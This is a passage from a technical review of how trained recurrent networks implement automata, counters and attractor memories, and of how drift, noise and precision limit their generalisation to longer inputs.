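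Their network had 100 ReLU units and a linear output. They trained it on every sequence of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 in all. They used plain gradient descent on the squared error, with small initial weights and no penalty on weight size. After training, the error was also close to zero on longer sequences, up to the longest they tried, 10,000 symbols.

To see how the solution formed, they extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. They recorded the hidden state after each training sequence and grouped these states by distance instead of using a grid. Two hidden states counted as the same automaton state if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

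At the start of training, the automaton had few states and random outputs, because small weights keep all the hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree that memorised the training sequences, with a separate state for each one. The tree's branches ended at length ten, so it gave no prediction for an eleventh symbol. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. At that point, the error dropped on sequences of all tested lengths at once.

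The final automaton still had far more than two states, but merging equivalent states reduced it to the two-state machine for parity. The redundant states are harmless because each gives the right outputs.

#### Why nearby states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation relies on the output function being continuous, so that nearby hidden states give similar outputs. Suppose two sequences should produce the same outputs from some point on, and the network already gives the correct outputs for one of them. Moving the other sequence's hidden state closer to that one's then reduces the error. Gradient descent therefore pulls the two hidden states together, although the training objective has no term for merging them.

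They turned this into equations for a single pair of hidden states, which they treat as free to move, with a linear approximation for the outputs. Let d be the initial distance between the two states and N the number of continuations in the training data, meaning the strings that can follow both sequences. Training ends with a squared distance of

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

where

A = d² − k D / d²

B² = k T

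D is the squared difference between the network's initial outputs for the two states, averaged over all continuations. T is the same average for the correct outputs. The number k is N times the ratio of the speed at which training moves the hidden states to the speed at which it changes the output function.

If the correct outputs ever differ, B is positive and so is the final distance, so the pair stays apart. If they always agree, B is zero, and the final distance is A when A is positive and zero when A is negative. Such a pair therefore merges exactly when A is negative, which requires the two states to start close enough together.

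Small initial weights bring them close. If each step initially shrinks distances by a factor G, two sequences have passed through that shrinkage as many times as the shorter of them has symbols. Call that number m, and let n be the length of the shortest continuation. The condition becomes, roughly,

C < N · G^(n − m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. Since G is below one, the right side grows with m. Suppose that G is 0.1 and two sequences have the same length. Making both one symbol longer multiplies the power of G by ten and roughly halves N, because fewer continuations fit within ten symbols. Longer sequences should therefore merge first, and more data and smaller initial weights should both help.

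The experiments broadly agree with this. Mergers occurred only above a certain sequence length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary, and fewer states were extracted from the networks on the accurate side. All these networks had learned their training data. Because the constant is unknown, the theory predicts the direction of each effect but not the position of the boundary.

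To explain the tree, the theory must also account for sequence length. In its simplest version, the hidden states of an agreeing pair only move closer together. But a ten-symbol sequence uses the recurrent weights ten times and a two-symbol sequence uses them twice, so a change in the weights moves the longer sequence's hidden state further. Because the two states move at different speeds, they can drift apart before they merge, and in the network this happened more often for pairs of very different lengths.

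#### What the mergers prove

All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on all future outputs. Random mergers would have paired an odd sequence with an even one about half the time. The agreement is less informative than this comparison suggests, because a network with almost no training error must give different outputs after an odd and an even sequence, so by continuity it can't have given them nearly the same hidden state. The large number of mergers still needed explaining. Van Rossem and Saxe ruled out the trivial explanation that all the hidden states had moved closer together until they fell within the cutoff, by showing that the average distance between them never decreased during training.

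They state that a finite extracted automaton must be correct at every length if training covered all sequences up to the number of states in the task's automaton. This does not quite follow, because transitions out of the longest training sequences lead to sequences of length eleven, whose outputs were not checked during training. A safer condition is that every ten-symbol sequence leaves the network in the same hidden state as some shorter sequence. One can then replace the first ten symbols of any longer sequence with that shorter one, and repeat until the whole sequence fits within the training lengths, where the output is right. Each replacement preserves the parity, because the two strings give the same output and the network is right about both.

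That argument works only if the shared states are identical, but the extraction only requires them to be within 1% of a standard deviation. If the update map doubled such a gap at every step, the gap would exceed one standard deviation after seven steps. A finite automaton extracted with a cutoff is therefore good evidence of correctness at every length only if the map doesn't amplify gaps smaller than the cutoff. The tests at length 10,000 suggest that it doesn't, but van Rossem and Saxe don't report measuring this. Displacing the hidden states, as Oliva and Lago-Fernández did, would test it directly.

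Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units gave similar results, as did training on randomly generated automata with up to seven states. Van Rossem and Saxe caution that an automaton may not fully describe networks with more complex or continuous inputs.

### An automaton hidden by drift

A network can also learn the right automaton and then fail on long inputs because something else disturbs it. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, reports a case where deleting one term from the update map is enough to separate the two. The networks belong to a family of linear recurrent models that engineers have proposed as cheaper alternatives to the Transformer. Their update map is

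h(t+1) = M(x) h(t) + b(x)

For each input symbol x, the matrix M(x) is a product of Householder reflections, which are matrices of the form I − 2uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector. Each reflection reverses the component of the hidden state along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector b(x), the additive path, is added to the hidden state and does not depend on it.

The tasks resemble a shell game. Each symbol stands for one of two fixed shuffles of a few objects, and after every symbol the network must report the position of one chosen object. With five objects, the automaton needs five states, one for each position. Reflections suit these tasks well because a single reflection can swap two coordinates. Moving four objects round in a circle takes three swaps, and moving five takes four. Howe found that networks with fewer reflections per symbol than the shuffles require couldn't learn the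 tasks even at the training length.

Howe compared networks with and without the additive path, using the same training budget and five random initialisations of each. All networks had 112 hidden units and were trained on 4,000 sequences of 32 symbols. The table gives the median accuracy at position 512 for networks with the smallest sufficient number of reflections. At position 32, the median was 100% in every case.

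| Task | With additive path | Trained without it | Path removed after training | Runs restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Four objects | 26% | 100% | 99% | 4 of 5 |
| Five objects, cycles of three and five | 22% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| Five objects, a swap and a cycle of five | 20% | 100% | 99% | 5 of 5 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 33% | 34% | 34% | 2 of 5 |

The networks in the first column do little or no better than guessing. The last two columns show the same networks after Howe set b(x) to zero, without retraining. On the top four tasks, this restored accuracy in 18 of 20 runs. So the reflections had already learned a good approximation to the automaton, but the additive path made it useless on long sequences.

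The region condition explains how a term can be harmless at length 32 but make the network fail by length 512. Without the additive term b(x), and if the reflections are right, the hidden state visits only one point for each position of the object. With b(x), the network adds a vector to the state at every step, and because reflections preserve a vector's norm, every past contribution stays at full size. By position 512, 16 times as many contributions have accumulated as at position 32. Their sum is about four times as large if they point in random directions, and 16 times as large if they line up. Eventually the sum carries the state out of its region.

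Howe also started some networks from a hand-built exact solution with the additive path at zero. Training moved them away from this solution by making the path grow, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 50% on parity and 23% on the harder five-object task. Networks without the path stayed at 100% from the same start. Howe suggests that the path grows because the training objective rewards larger scores for answers that are already right. Reflections can't enlarge the hidden state, so the additive path is the only part of the update map that can. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately.

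Before the main runs, Howe recorded a prediction that networks with the path relied on it, so removing it would ruin their accuracy even at position 32. But accuracy at that position survived the removal in all 49 runs that had learned the training length. This counts in the study's favour, because Howe had not set out to find this result.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute failures at long lengths to hidden states that never arose in training. Howe argues that the exact starts are evidence against this, because the network begins with all the right states and still leaves them. But the two accounts seem compatible, because the growing sum moves the hidden state into regions where the output was never trained, and Howe identifies the part of the update map that moves it there.

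The study has one author and covers one family of networks, with five runs per condition, and the predictions were registered only in the author's own repository. Howe notes that a different architecture solves the five-object problem at long lengths with an additive term, so such terms are not always harmful. In a language model, the additive path also carries information from the earlier text, which removing the path would discard. On parity, when the network had more reflections than necessary, removing the path restored only one or two of five runs.

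The reflections also preserve distances, so they never shrink an error, and a network made only of them has no attractors. By Casey's theorem, such a network can't be robust to persistent noise. Its accuracy at position 512 depends on how precisely training set the vectors u. If each symbol turned the state by 0.001 radians too much, the error would be about half a radian after 512 symbols and five radians, most of a full turn, after 5,000. A median of 99% suggests that some of the restored automata are already slightly off. Howe's criterion for success was an accuracy above 90% at position 512, so the results support the program description up to about that length but not at every length.

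This weakness may show up in counting modulo 3. A network can do this by rotating its hidden state a third of a circle for each count. An error of 0.1° per turn then adds up to 51° after 512 turns, close to the 60° at which the nearest answer changes. Howe observed systematic rotational drift on this task, even without the additive path. But the cycles of three and five in the third task are also rotations, and networks trained without the path succeeded on that task. Howe does not explain the difference.

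A designer can build the correction in instead of relying on precision. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that a system can generalise to any length only if it converges to discrete attractors that stop noise from accumulating. Wei's model repeatedly applies one learned local rule at every position of the input until the result stops changing. It learns with continuous values but uses a discrete set of symbols when it runs. Wei reports 100% accuracy on additions with a million digits after training on 16 digits. The finite-state description of each position is true by construction, because the discrete symbols leave no small errors to carry forward. Training only has to get the local rule right, and that rule has finitely many cases.

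## Counters and graded memories: how errors grow with time

A network that implements a finite state table can be right on strings of every length because it keeps each state in a separate region. Some tasks need more states than any finite table has, because the network must remember a number that can be arbitrarily large. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings with n a's followed by n b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

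Researchers usually pose this as a prediction task. The network reads one string after another and predicts each next letter. It can't predict when the a's will stop, but the first b determines the rest of the string. The test is whether, after exactly n b's, the network predicts the a that starts the next string.

Suppose training covers n from 0 to 10. As Wiles and colleagues point out, an automaton with 22 states accepts exactly those 11 strings. A network that worked like this automaton would fail at n = 11, while a network that counts should never fail. Small trained networks usually fail at some larger n, and predicting which one requires knowing how they store the number.

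### Counting by contraction and expansion

In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks with two hidden units on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 11. Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose value rose with each a and fell with each b. After two million training steps, four networks were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18.

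While the network reads a's, its update map has an attracting fixed point. The state jumps from one side of this point to the other and gets closer with every a, so its distance from the point stores the number of a's. The map for b has a different fixed point, which repels the state in one direction. The first b moves the state close to this second point, at a distance that depends on how close the a's had brought it to the first. Each further b moves the state farther away, and when the distance passes a boundary, the network predicts an a. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

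In round numbers, the distance starts at 1, each a multiplies it by 0.5, and each b multiplies it by 1.96. The network signals the end of the string when the distance rises past 0.707. For n = 3, the a's shrink the distance to 0.125, and the b's raise it to 0.245, 0.480 and 0.941, so the signal correctly comes at the third b. A second factor of exactly 2 would return the distance to 1 for every n, but with 1.96, each a and b together shrink it by 2%.

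| n | Distance after n b's | Number of b's before the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.941 | 3 |
| 17 | 0.709 | 17 |
| 18 | 0.695 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 51 |
| 51 | 0.357 | 53 |

The count is right up to n = 17 and fails at 18. From 18 to 50 the signal comes exactly one letter late, and at 51 it starts to come two letters late. The two factors and the boundary therefore predict the first failure and the kind of error, while the description "it counts" is correct only up to n = 17.

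A better boundary helps only a little. Let λ be the expansion factor and p the product of the two factors, with p just below 1. After the last b the distance is pⁿ, and one letter earlier it is pⁿ/λ. To be right for every n from 1 to N, the boundary must lie below p^N and above p/λ, which is possible only if

N < 1 + ln λ / |ln p|

With λ = 1.96 and p = 0.98, the limit is 34. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the mismatch between the factors, so counting ten times as far requires them to match ten times as closely.

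Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, identified two conditions for counting beyond the training data. The largest eigenvalues of the maps for *a* and *b*, in absolute value, should be reciprocals, and the fixed point for *a* should lie on the line along which the fixed point for *b* attracts. The first *b* then carries the state along this line and preserves the stored distance.

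Bodén and Blair (2001), in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses*, tested these conditions on a slightly different design, also with two state units. About 150 of 1,200 networks learned all strings up to n = 10, and about 80% of those counted by oscillation. In a sample of 60, the eigenvalues averaged −0.68 for a and −1.42 for b, where the minus signs mean that the state changes sides at each step. Their product averaged 0.96, so the second condition held almost exactly. By the formula above, a linear counter with these average rates would reach about n = 10 at best, which was also the largest n used in training.

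Bodén and Blair then trained the networks further and recorded each one's best performance along the way. The oscillating networks reached n = 18.9 on average, and the best reached 29. For a linear counter with the same expansion rate, reaching 19 requires a product within 2% of 1. Most of the other successful networks spiralled in towards one fixed point and back out from another in the opposite direction. They generalised only to 12.6 on average.

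Noise limits this kind of counter even more severely than a mismatch does. Suppose the factors are exactly 0.5 and 2, and an error of 0.001 enters just before the first b. Each b doubles the error, so after n b's it has grown to 0.001 × 2ⁿ. The count is still correct at n = 8 but fails at n = 9. Making the noise a thousand times smaller raises the highest correct count by only about ten, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

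The same precision makes the solution hard to learn. With small initial weights both maps contract, so the map for b has to pass through a bifurcation at an eigenvalue of −1 before it can expand. Both eigenvalues then have to stay fairly close to −1 to fit in many oscillations, and small weight changes have large effects there. In Wiles and Elman's experiment, a third round of one million training steps destroyed every solution that had worked beyond the training range. They extended their best network's range to n = 85 by adjusting the recurrent weights by hand. Wiles and colleagues describe a search that kept a random weight change only if it improved performance, which found a network that worked up to n = 49. They note that describing that network as an automaton takes 100 states, while the dynamical description needs only four eigenvectors and the matching of two rates.

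The mechanism extends to harder languages. For strings of n a's, then n b's, then n c's, a network has to count down as it reads the b's while also storing their number for the c's. Wiles and colleagues found that networks did this by expanding in one direction and contracting in another at the same time. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* also reports networks that copy and store counts as well as produce them.

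Nested brackets are harder because the count can go up and down repeatedly. Bodén and Blair trained 300 networks on them, starting from small random weights, and all failed. Of 40 networks that had first learned aⁿbⁿ, 11 got all 20 test strings right. On 100 new strings, the oscillating networks averaged 78 right and the spiralling ones averaged 52. A test of 20 strings was therefore too small to show that a network had learned to count brackets in general.

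### Counting by addition

An LSTM can count in the ordinary way. It has memory cells that it updates by

c(t+1) = f c(t) + u(t)

where f is the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, and u(t) depends on the input and the rest of the hidden state. If f is 1 and u is +1 for each a and −1 for each b, the cell stores the difference between the number of a's and b's. Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ in 2001.

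The table compares the adding counter with the contracting one, which uses factors of 0.5 and 2 and a boundary of 0.707. The adding counter signals the end when its cell falls below 0.5. Each entry is the largest n for which every count up to n is right, calculated for the worst case.

| Flaw | Contract and expand | Add and subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor or subtracted amount 0.1% too small | 346 | 499 |
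| State shrinks by an extra 0.1% at every step | 173 | 22 |
| Error of up to 0.001 at every step | 6 | 249 |
| Rounding to 32 bits | low twenties | about 16.8 million |

An adding counter handles noise far better because errors only add up. Rounding hardly affects it, since the standard 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. The main source of error is the forget gate. If f is 0.999, the cell loses more per step when the count is high, so the error grows with the square of n, and at n = 23 the signal already comes one letter early. If f is 0.999999, the count stays accurate enough up to about n = 700. The description "it adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b" therefore predicts an LSTM's behavior well only if the gate is close enough to 1 on the relevant inputs, which has to be checked.

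Counting by addition also requires a wide range of values. If a unit's values are squashed between −1 and 1, counting to 1,000 requires steps of about 0.001, and an error of that size at every step would ruin the count. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed in 2018 that, at finite precision, LSTMs and ReLU networks have the capacity to count indefinitely, but networks with squashed units do not.

A trained network that counts by moving along an internal number line may move by the same amount for each item only in part of its state space. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* trained networks on problems that required counts up to 5 and tested them up to 9. The networks generalised by drifting continuously along an internal number line, and they did best when their activity stayed within the linear regimes visited in training.

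### Unlimited computation in a bounded state

Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines relies on a similar way of storing information in a distance. A stack is a list where a machine can add (push) or remove (pop) items only at the top. They store a stack of 0s and 1s as one number z between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The operations are simple:

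- To push the bit s, replace z with z/4 + (2s + 1)/4.
- To read the top bit, check whether z is below 1/2 (a 0) or at least 3/4 (a 1).
- To pop the bit s, replace z with 4z − (2s + 1).

Pushing a 1 onto the empty stack gives 0.75, and pushing a 0 on top of that gives 0.4375. Popping the 0 gives 0.75 again. Two such stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, with one for each side of the reading head.

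Every push divides the older contents by four, and every pop multiplies them by four, along with any error. The encoding uses two binary digits per item, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant binary digits, can hold 26 items. A deeper stack needs more precision, so the proof has to assume unlimited precision.

Moore's *Dynamical recognizers* (1998) began to classify languages by the dynamical systems that can recognise them. Wiles and colleagues argue that precision is a better measure of such systems' resources than the amount of memory. In line with this, Rodriguez and Elman (1999), in *Watching the Transients*, describe a trained network as a limited counter.

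Wiles and colleagues also defend describing the network as a program. A desktop computer is technically a finite automaton, but it is more useful to treat it as a Turing machine that sometimes runs out of memory. Linguists likewise credit people with a grammar that allows unlimited nesting, although people make mistakes on deeply nested sentences. On this view, the network has learned to count, and its errors reflect limits on performance. This seems a fair description of what it has learned, but for unfamiliar inputs we usually need to know where the errors start. A computer's memory size is listed in its specification, whereas finding a trained counter's limit requires measuring its rates.

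A small trained network can also behave in ways that no finite automaton can fully describe, even when a finite automaton could do the task. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained networks with two hidden units on seven small sets of strings, each of which an automaton with at most five states can classify. They then extracted automata from the networks using grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 cells. If a network behaves like a finite automaton, the number of extracted states should stop growing as the grid becomes finer. For one network whose task needs only three states, the number grew from 341 to 881. Three of the seven networks showed such growth even after 10,000 passes through the data.

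In another network, the extraction gave up to 2,564 states after training pass 371 and exactly the four states of the known automaton after pass 372. The weights had moved by only 0.004 in total between the two passes. A grid can't prove that a network needs infinitely many states, but this case suggests that a tiny change in the weights can determine whether the network has a short description as a program.

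### Why line attractors break

A counter stores whole numbers, but other tasks require a network to hold a graded quantity, such as an angle, through a delay. The ideal mechanism is a continuous attractor, which can be a line attractor for a quantity such as accumulated evidence or a ring attractor for a direction. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) describes the continuous attractor as a widely used concept in theoretical neuroscience.

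Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other. In continuous time, the activities change at the rates

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − x₁)

Every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 is a fixed point, so the network can store 0.3 as (0.3, 0.7) and keep it forever. If something pushes the state off this line, the state returns to the line at a rate of 2.

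If the inhibition is 1% weaker (−0.99 instead of −1), only one fixed point remains, at about (0.503, 0.503). The difference between the units shrinks by about 1% per unit of time, so every stored value fades towards the same one. If the inhibition is 1% stronger (−1.01), the middle fixed point is unstable. The difference grows at the same rate until the state reaches (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the network can store only one bit instead of a graded value.

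In discrete time, a line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1. An eigenvalue of 0.999 keeps 90% of a stored value after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, while an eigenvalue slightly above 1 makes the value grow. Almost any change to the weights moves the eigenvalue off 1, and training changes the weights at every update, so we should not expect an exact line attractor in a trained network.

Continuous rings of fixed points break up in the same way. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-neuron model of the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading. The ring broke into 2 to 12 separate fixed points, with attractors and saddles alternating around the ring.

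### How drift speed bounds the error

In all these examples the state stays on or near the original line or ring and moves along it slowly. Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Fenichel. The theorem applies when the set of fixed points is connected and bounded, the dynamics are smooth enough, and states return to the set at a rate clearly above zero. If the change to the dynamics is small enough, the new system has a slow manifold, a set of states that is close to the original set and has the same shape. Nearby states converge to this manifold. States on the manifold stay there, except perhaps at its ends, and drift along it at a speed proportional to the size of the change. The theorem doesn't give a threshold for how small the change must be in a given network.

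They also prove a converse. If no point on a slow manifold of this kind moves faster than some speed η, a change to the dynamics no larger than η turns it back into a continuous attractor. The maximum drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from the ideal, and it limits the memory error:

average error after time t ≤ t × maximum drift speed

The average is taken over all stored values. With the factor of 0.999 and values between −1 and 1, the fastest drift is 0.001 per step. After 100 steps the bound is 0.1, and a stored 1 has lost 0.095. After 1,000 steps the bound is 1, and the loss is 0.63. After 10,000 steps the bound is 10, which is uninformative because no value can lose more than its whole size.

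At long delays, the error depends on where the drift leads. On a ring, the theorem allows two usual outcomes. In the first, attractors and saddles alternate around the ring, and each stored angle drifts to the nearest attractor in its direction of flow. In the second, the state circulates as a limit cycle, and the error can reach 180°.

Suppose two networks drift at no more than 0.0005 radians per step, but one has 12 evenly spaced attractors on its ring and the other has four. After 256 steps, both have an average error of at most 7.3°, so a test at that delay may not distinguish them. After a very long delay, if the saddles lie halfway between the attractors, the average error is 7.5° for the first network and 22.5° for the second.

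Ságodi and colleagues found this pattern in simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 hidden units, trained to remember a target on a circle or to track a heading from its angular velocity. All the solutions had a ring-shaped slow manifold, usually with separate fixed points on it. On the heading task, the memory error stayed within the bound at the trained length of 256 steps. Networks that did equally well at that length could differ greatly in the limit of infinite time, where the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

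The program description "it stores the angle" would be good enough for these networks at the trained delay but wrong at much longer ones. At very long delays, "it stores one of 12 directions" or "it stores one of four directions" works instead. Describing what happens at the delays in between, and working out how long that period lasts, requires the drift along the ring. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and it leaves out random noise, which also pushes the state along the ring.

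*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that the drift can be slowed by divisive normalization, in which the network divides each unit's activity by a measure of the whole group's activity. On the task of remembering a target, these networks had a maximum drift speed of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ across random initialisations and network sizes. Their memory is much better, though still finite. By the bound above, the average error stays below 0.1 for at least 100 units of time at the higher speed and 1,000 at the lower.

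### How trained networks arrange their memories

Slow manifolds can appear suddenly during training. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained networks of 40 units to remember two numbers that arrived at different times and to output their sum at the end of 40 steps. In one network, accuracy stayed low for 120 passes through the data and then rose abruptly, just after the arrangement of slow points changed. In another, a second arm of slow points appeared at pass 800, with only a small spike in the training error. The arms became a plane around pass 2,500, when performance improved.

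To see whether these were true fixed points, Haputhanthri and colleagues studied simpler networks whose recurrent activity they could summarise in one variable. These networks formed an approximate line attractor that covered the whole range of possible sums, with a very small but nonzero drift. The line can form without any bifurcation, so counting fixed points during training could miss the moment when the network acquires its memory. The description "it adds the two numbers" fits the trained delay of 40 steps, but it shouldn't hold at every delay because the line drifts.

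When a network stores several items, the way it represents them may change over time. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, prove that if m numbers specify the whole input sequence, the hidden states lie on a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra one. In a network that had to recall a sequence of items, this manifold was a higher-dimensional version of a ring, with a circular direction for each item. It stretched and shrank during the trial so that different memories became available at different times. The drift bound assumes a fixed manifold, so it applies better to a delay without input than to this kind of recall.

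### Exact counts on rings

A ring with separate attractors is a poor memory for angles but can be a very good counter. If the ring has p evenly spaced attractors and each input pulse moves the state exactly one place along, it counts modulo p. Small errors disappear at each step because the state settles into the nearest attractor. As long as the errors stay small enough, the region condition holds and the count remains exact for any number of pulses.

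He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, combine several such rings into a "clock". Rings of 3 and 4 places that advance together return to their joint starting position only after 12 steps. In general, if no two ring sizes share a factor, the number of counts the clock can distinguish is the product of the sizes. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 places need 28 units in total and distinguish 2,310 counts.

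The system uses three clocks, a memory that files each record under the current clock readings, and a trained network that moves the clocks. The network receives only what the memory recorded the last time a clock showed the requested reading, never the readings themselves. To reverse a string, the system moves a clock forward one place for each input symbol and back one place for each output symbol.

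This design leads to an exact forecast of failure. Let L be the number of counts the clock distinguishes and n the length of the string. If n is at most L, every answer is right. If n is larger, the first L answers are still right, but each later one retrieves a symbol from the wrong place, a multiple of L away. On random bits, half of those are right by chance, so the accuracy should be

(L + ½(n − L)) / n

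With rings of 3, 4 and 5 places, L is 60, and the formula gives an accuracy of 56% for a string of 500 symbols. He and Wu trained the system on strings of at most 40 symbols, then swapped the rings without retraining. The measured accuracy differed from the formula's prediction by 0.27 percentage points on average. With rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 places, L is 1,062,347, and the system reversed strings of a million symbols without error.

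Here the program description "it counts modulo L", unlike "it counts", predicts both the successes and the failures. The prediction doesn't require the drift rates, because the attractors remove small errors. When He and Wu simulated the rings as noisy neurons, the clocks never slipped in 32,000 steps at noise levels up to 0.8. Without separate attractors, the clocks slipped in 12% of steps at the highest noise level. In another test, He and Wu kept the clock readings graded, so the memory averaged over similar readings instead of finding an exact match. Every run still learned its training lengths, but at length 500 accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the tasks that required looking back.

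He and Wu built the clocks and the memory by hand and trained only the network that operates them, so their results don't show that ordinary training would produce an exact counter. Their comparison with LSTMs suggests that it often doesn't. On the same 15 tasks, 19 LSTM runs succeeded at the training lengths, and 12 of those also succeeded up to length 500. All 12 were on tasks that a finite automaton can solve.

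## Networks that agree in training and differ outside it

Two networks trained to store an angle can make the same errors at the delay used in training and very different errors at longer delays. If training nearly always produces the same dynamics, we can analyse one network and apply the results to others trained on the same task, but if such differences are common, we learn little about the others this way.

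### The case for universality

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) argued that networks trained on the same task share much of their dynamics. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine-wave generator and a version of the context task in which the network reports a running total. The networks covered four designs (including LSTMs and GRUs), two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random initialisations of each combination.

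They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align the hidden states of two networks given the same inputs. Geometry varied systematically with the networks' design and nonlinearity. In the context task, trained ReLU networks were closer to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks, so geometric similarity of this kind is a poor guide to what a network does.

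They then compared the networks' fixed points. For the three-bit memory, they started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went. The results form a graph whose nodes are fixed points and whose edges give the probability of moving from one to another. These graphs were very similar across all designs. Sine-wave networks of every design had the same kinds of fixed points that Sussillo and Barak had found in a single network, and context networks of every design had the same kinds that Mante and colleagues had found in one.

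The agreement was incomplete. The arrangement of points along the context networks' line attractors still depended on the nonlinearity, and the gated designs spread the running total over many slow directions, while the simple networks used one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could also only compare graphs with equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the networks with an unusual number. These were less than 10% of the total, but they were also the networks most likely to break the pattern.

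### What happens after the last trained step

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, came to what they call a superficially opposite result. They began with a network of two units and four weights, which evolves in continuous time without input:

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

A network's state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Training penalises only its distance from the target at that moment. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 networks from random weights and picked out three with different dynamics. The first has an attracting fixed point near the target, so its state stays there after time 10. The second has a limit cycle that passes near the target, so its state leaves and keeps coming back. In the third, activity grows for a while, passes through the target and then gradually decays to zero.

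A simpler version of the task, which they solve exactly, makes it easy to see how this happens. The network is linear, h(t+1) = W h(t), and has to get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. Here are three solutions that one can check by hand:

| Weights W | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0; 1, 1] | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Rotation by 45° | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
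| [0.5, −0.25; 1, 0.5] | (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0) | (0, 0.06) |

All three networks have zero training error, and further training would not separate them, but their eigenvalues differ. The first network has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and holds its state. The second has a complex pair of absolute value 1, so its state rotates once every eight steps. The third has a pair of absolute value 0.71, so its state shrinks by half every two steps. We can predict each of these behaviors from the weights, without running the network past step 2. A test at step 10 alone would not distinguish the first two.

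Reversing the sign of all the weights gives another solution, because the reversals cancel over two steps. The new network agrees with the old one at every even step and has the opposite state at every odd step. More generally, Turner and colleagues show that the same two-step map can come from two or four different weight matrices, which lie on separate branches.

In the nonlinear network too, some solutions lie on one continuous surface in the space of weights, and others lie in separate regions. A bifurcation occurs along the continuous surface, so a network can change from one kind of dynamics to another without leaving the set of good solutions. The initial weights largely determine which solution training reaches, but the choice of nonlinearity also matters. With ReLU units, no network converged to a limit cycle, but in some the state grew without bound.

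### Three tasks with pulses and delays

A task that checks the state at a single instant is an extreme case. Turner and colleagues therefore trained 400 simple tanh networks, each with 20 to 50 hidden units, on each of three neuroscience tasks.

- In delayed discrimination, two pulses of different amplitudes between 2 and 10 arrive up to 24 steps apart, and the network has to report which was larger.
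- In interval discrimination, the network reports which of two intervals was longer. Each lasts 10 to 30 steps.
- In interval reproduction, a Ready pulse and a Set pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network has to produce a Go pulse after waiting the same time again.

Turner and colleagues stopped training when the mean squared error fell to 0.0001, then tested the networks with each task parameter raised above the range used in training.

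Two of the networks trained to reproduce intervals had clearly learned different methods. One moved along the same path in state space during both intervals. After the Ready pulse, the state began to count down along this path. The Set pulse moved it back to an earlier point, and it counted down again to the Go output. When the interval was too long, the state reached the end of the path and the network produced its Go pulse before the Set pulse arrived. The other network used separate regions of state space for the two intervals. Its path after the Ready pulse was almost a circle, and longer intervals showed that it was a limit cycle.

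A program description such as "wait as long as the interval you measured" fits both networks equally well between 20 and 50 steps. At long intervals, the first network answers too early, so the description is wrong for it, and nothing in the description indicates what kind of error to expect.

For delayed discrimination, some networks held the first amplitude at slow points, and others used a separate limit cycle for each amplitude. The delays varied in training, so the second pulse reached the oscillating networks at unpredictable phases of the cycle, but they still compared the amplitudes correctly. The oscillation reached the output only beyond the trained range. Finding an oscillation in a network's activity on familiar inputs is therefore a reason to suspect that it will fail on unfamiliar ones, but doesn't show where the failures begin. For interval discrimination, the relation between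 the paths and the errors was less clear.

### Reducing a network to a graph

With 1,200 networks, there are too many to examine the paths in each one individually. These tasks also depend on activity that is still changing when the answer is due, so a map of fixed points would leave out much of the computation. Turner and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that reduces each network to a small directed graph.

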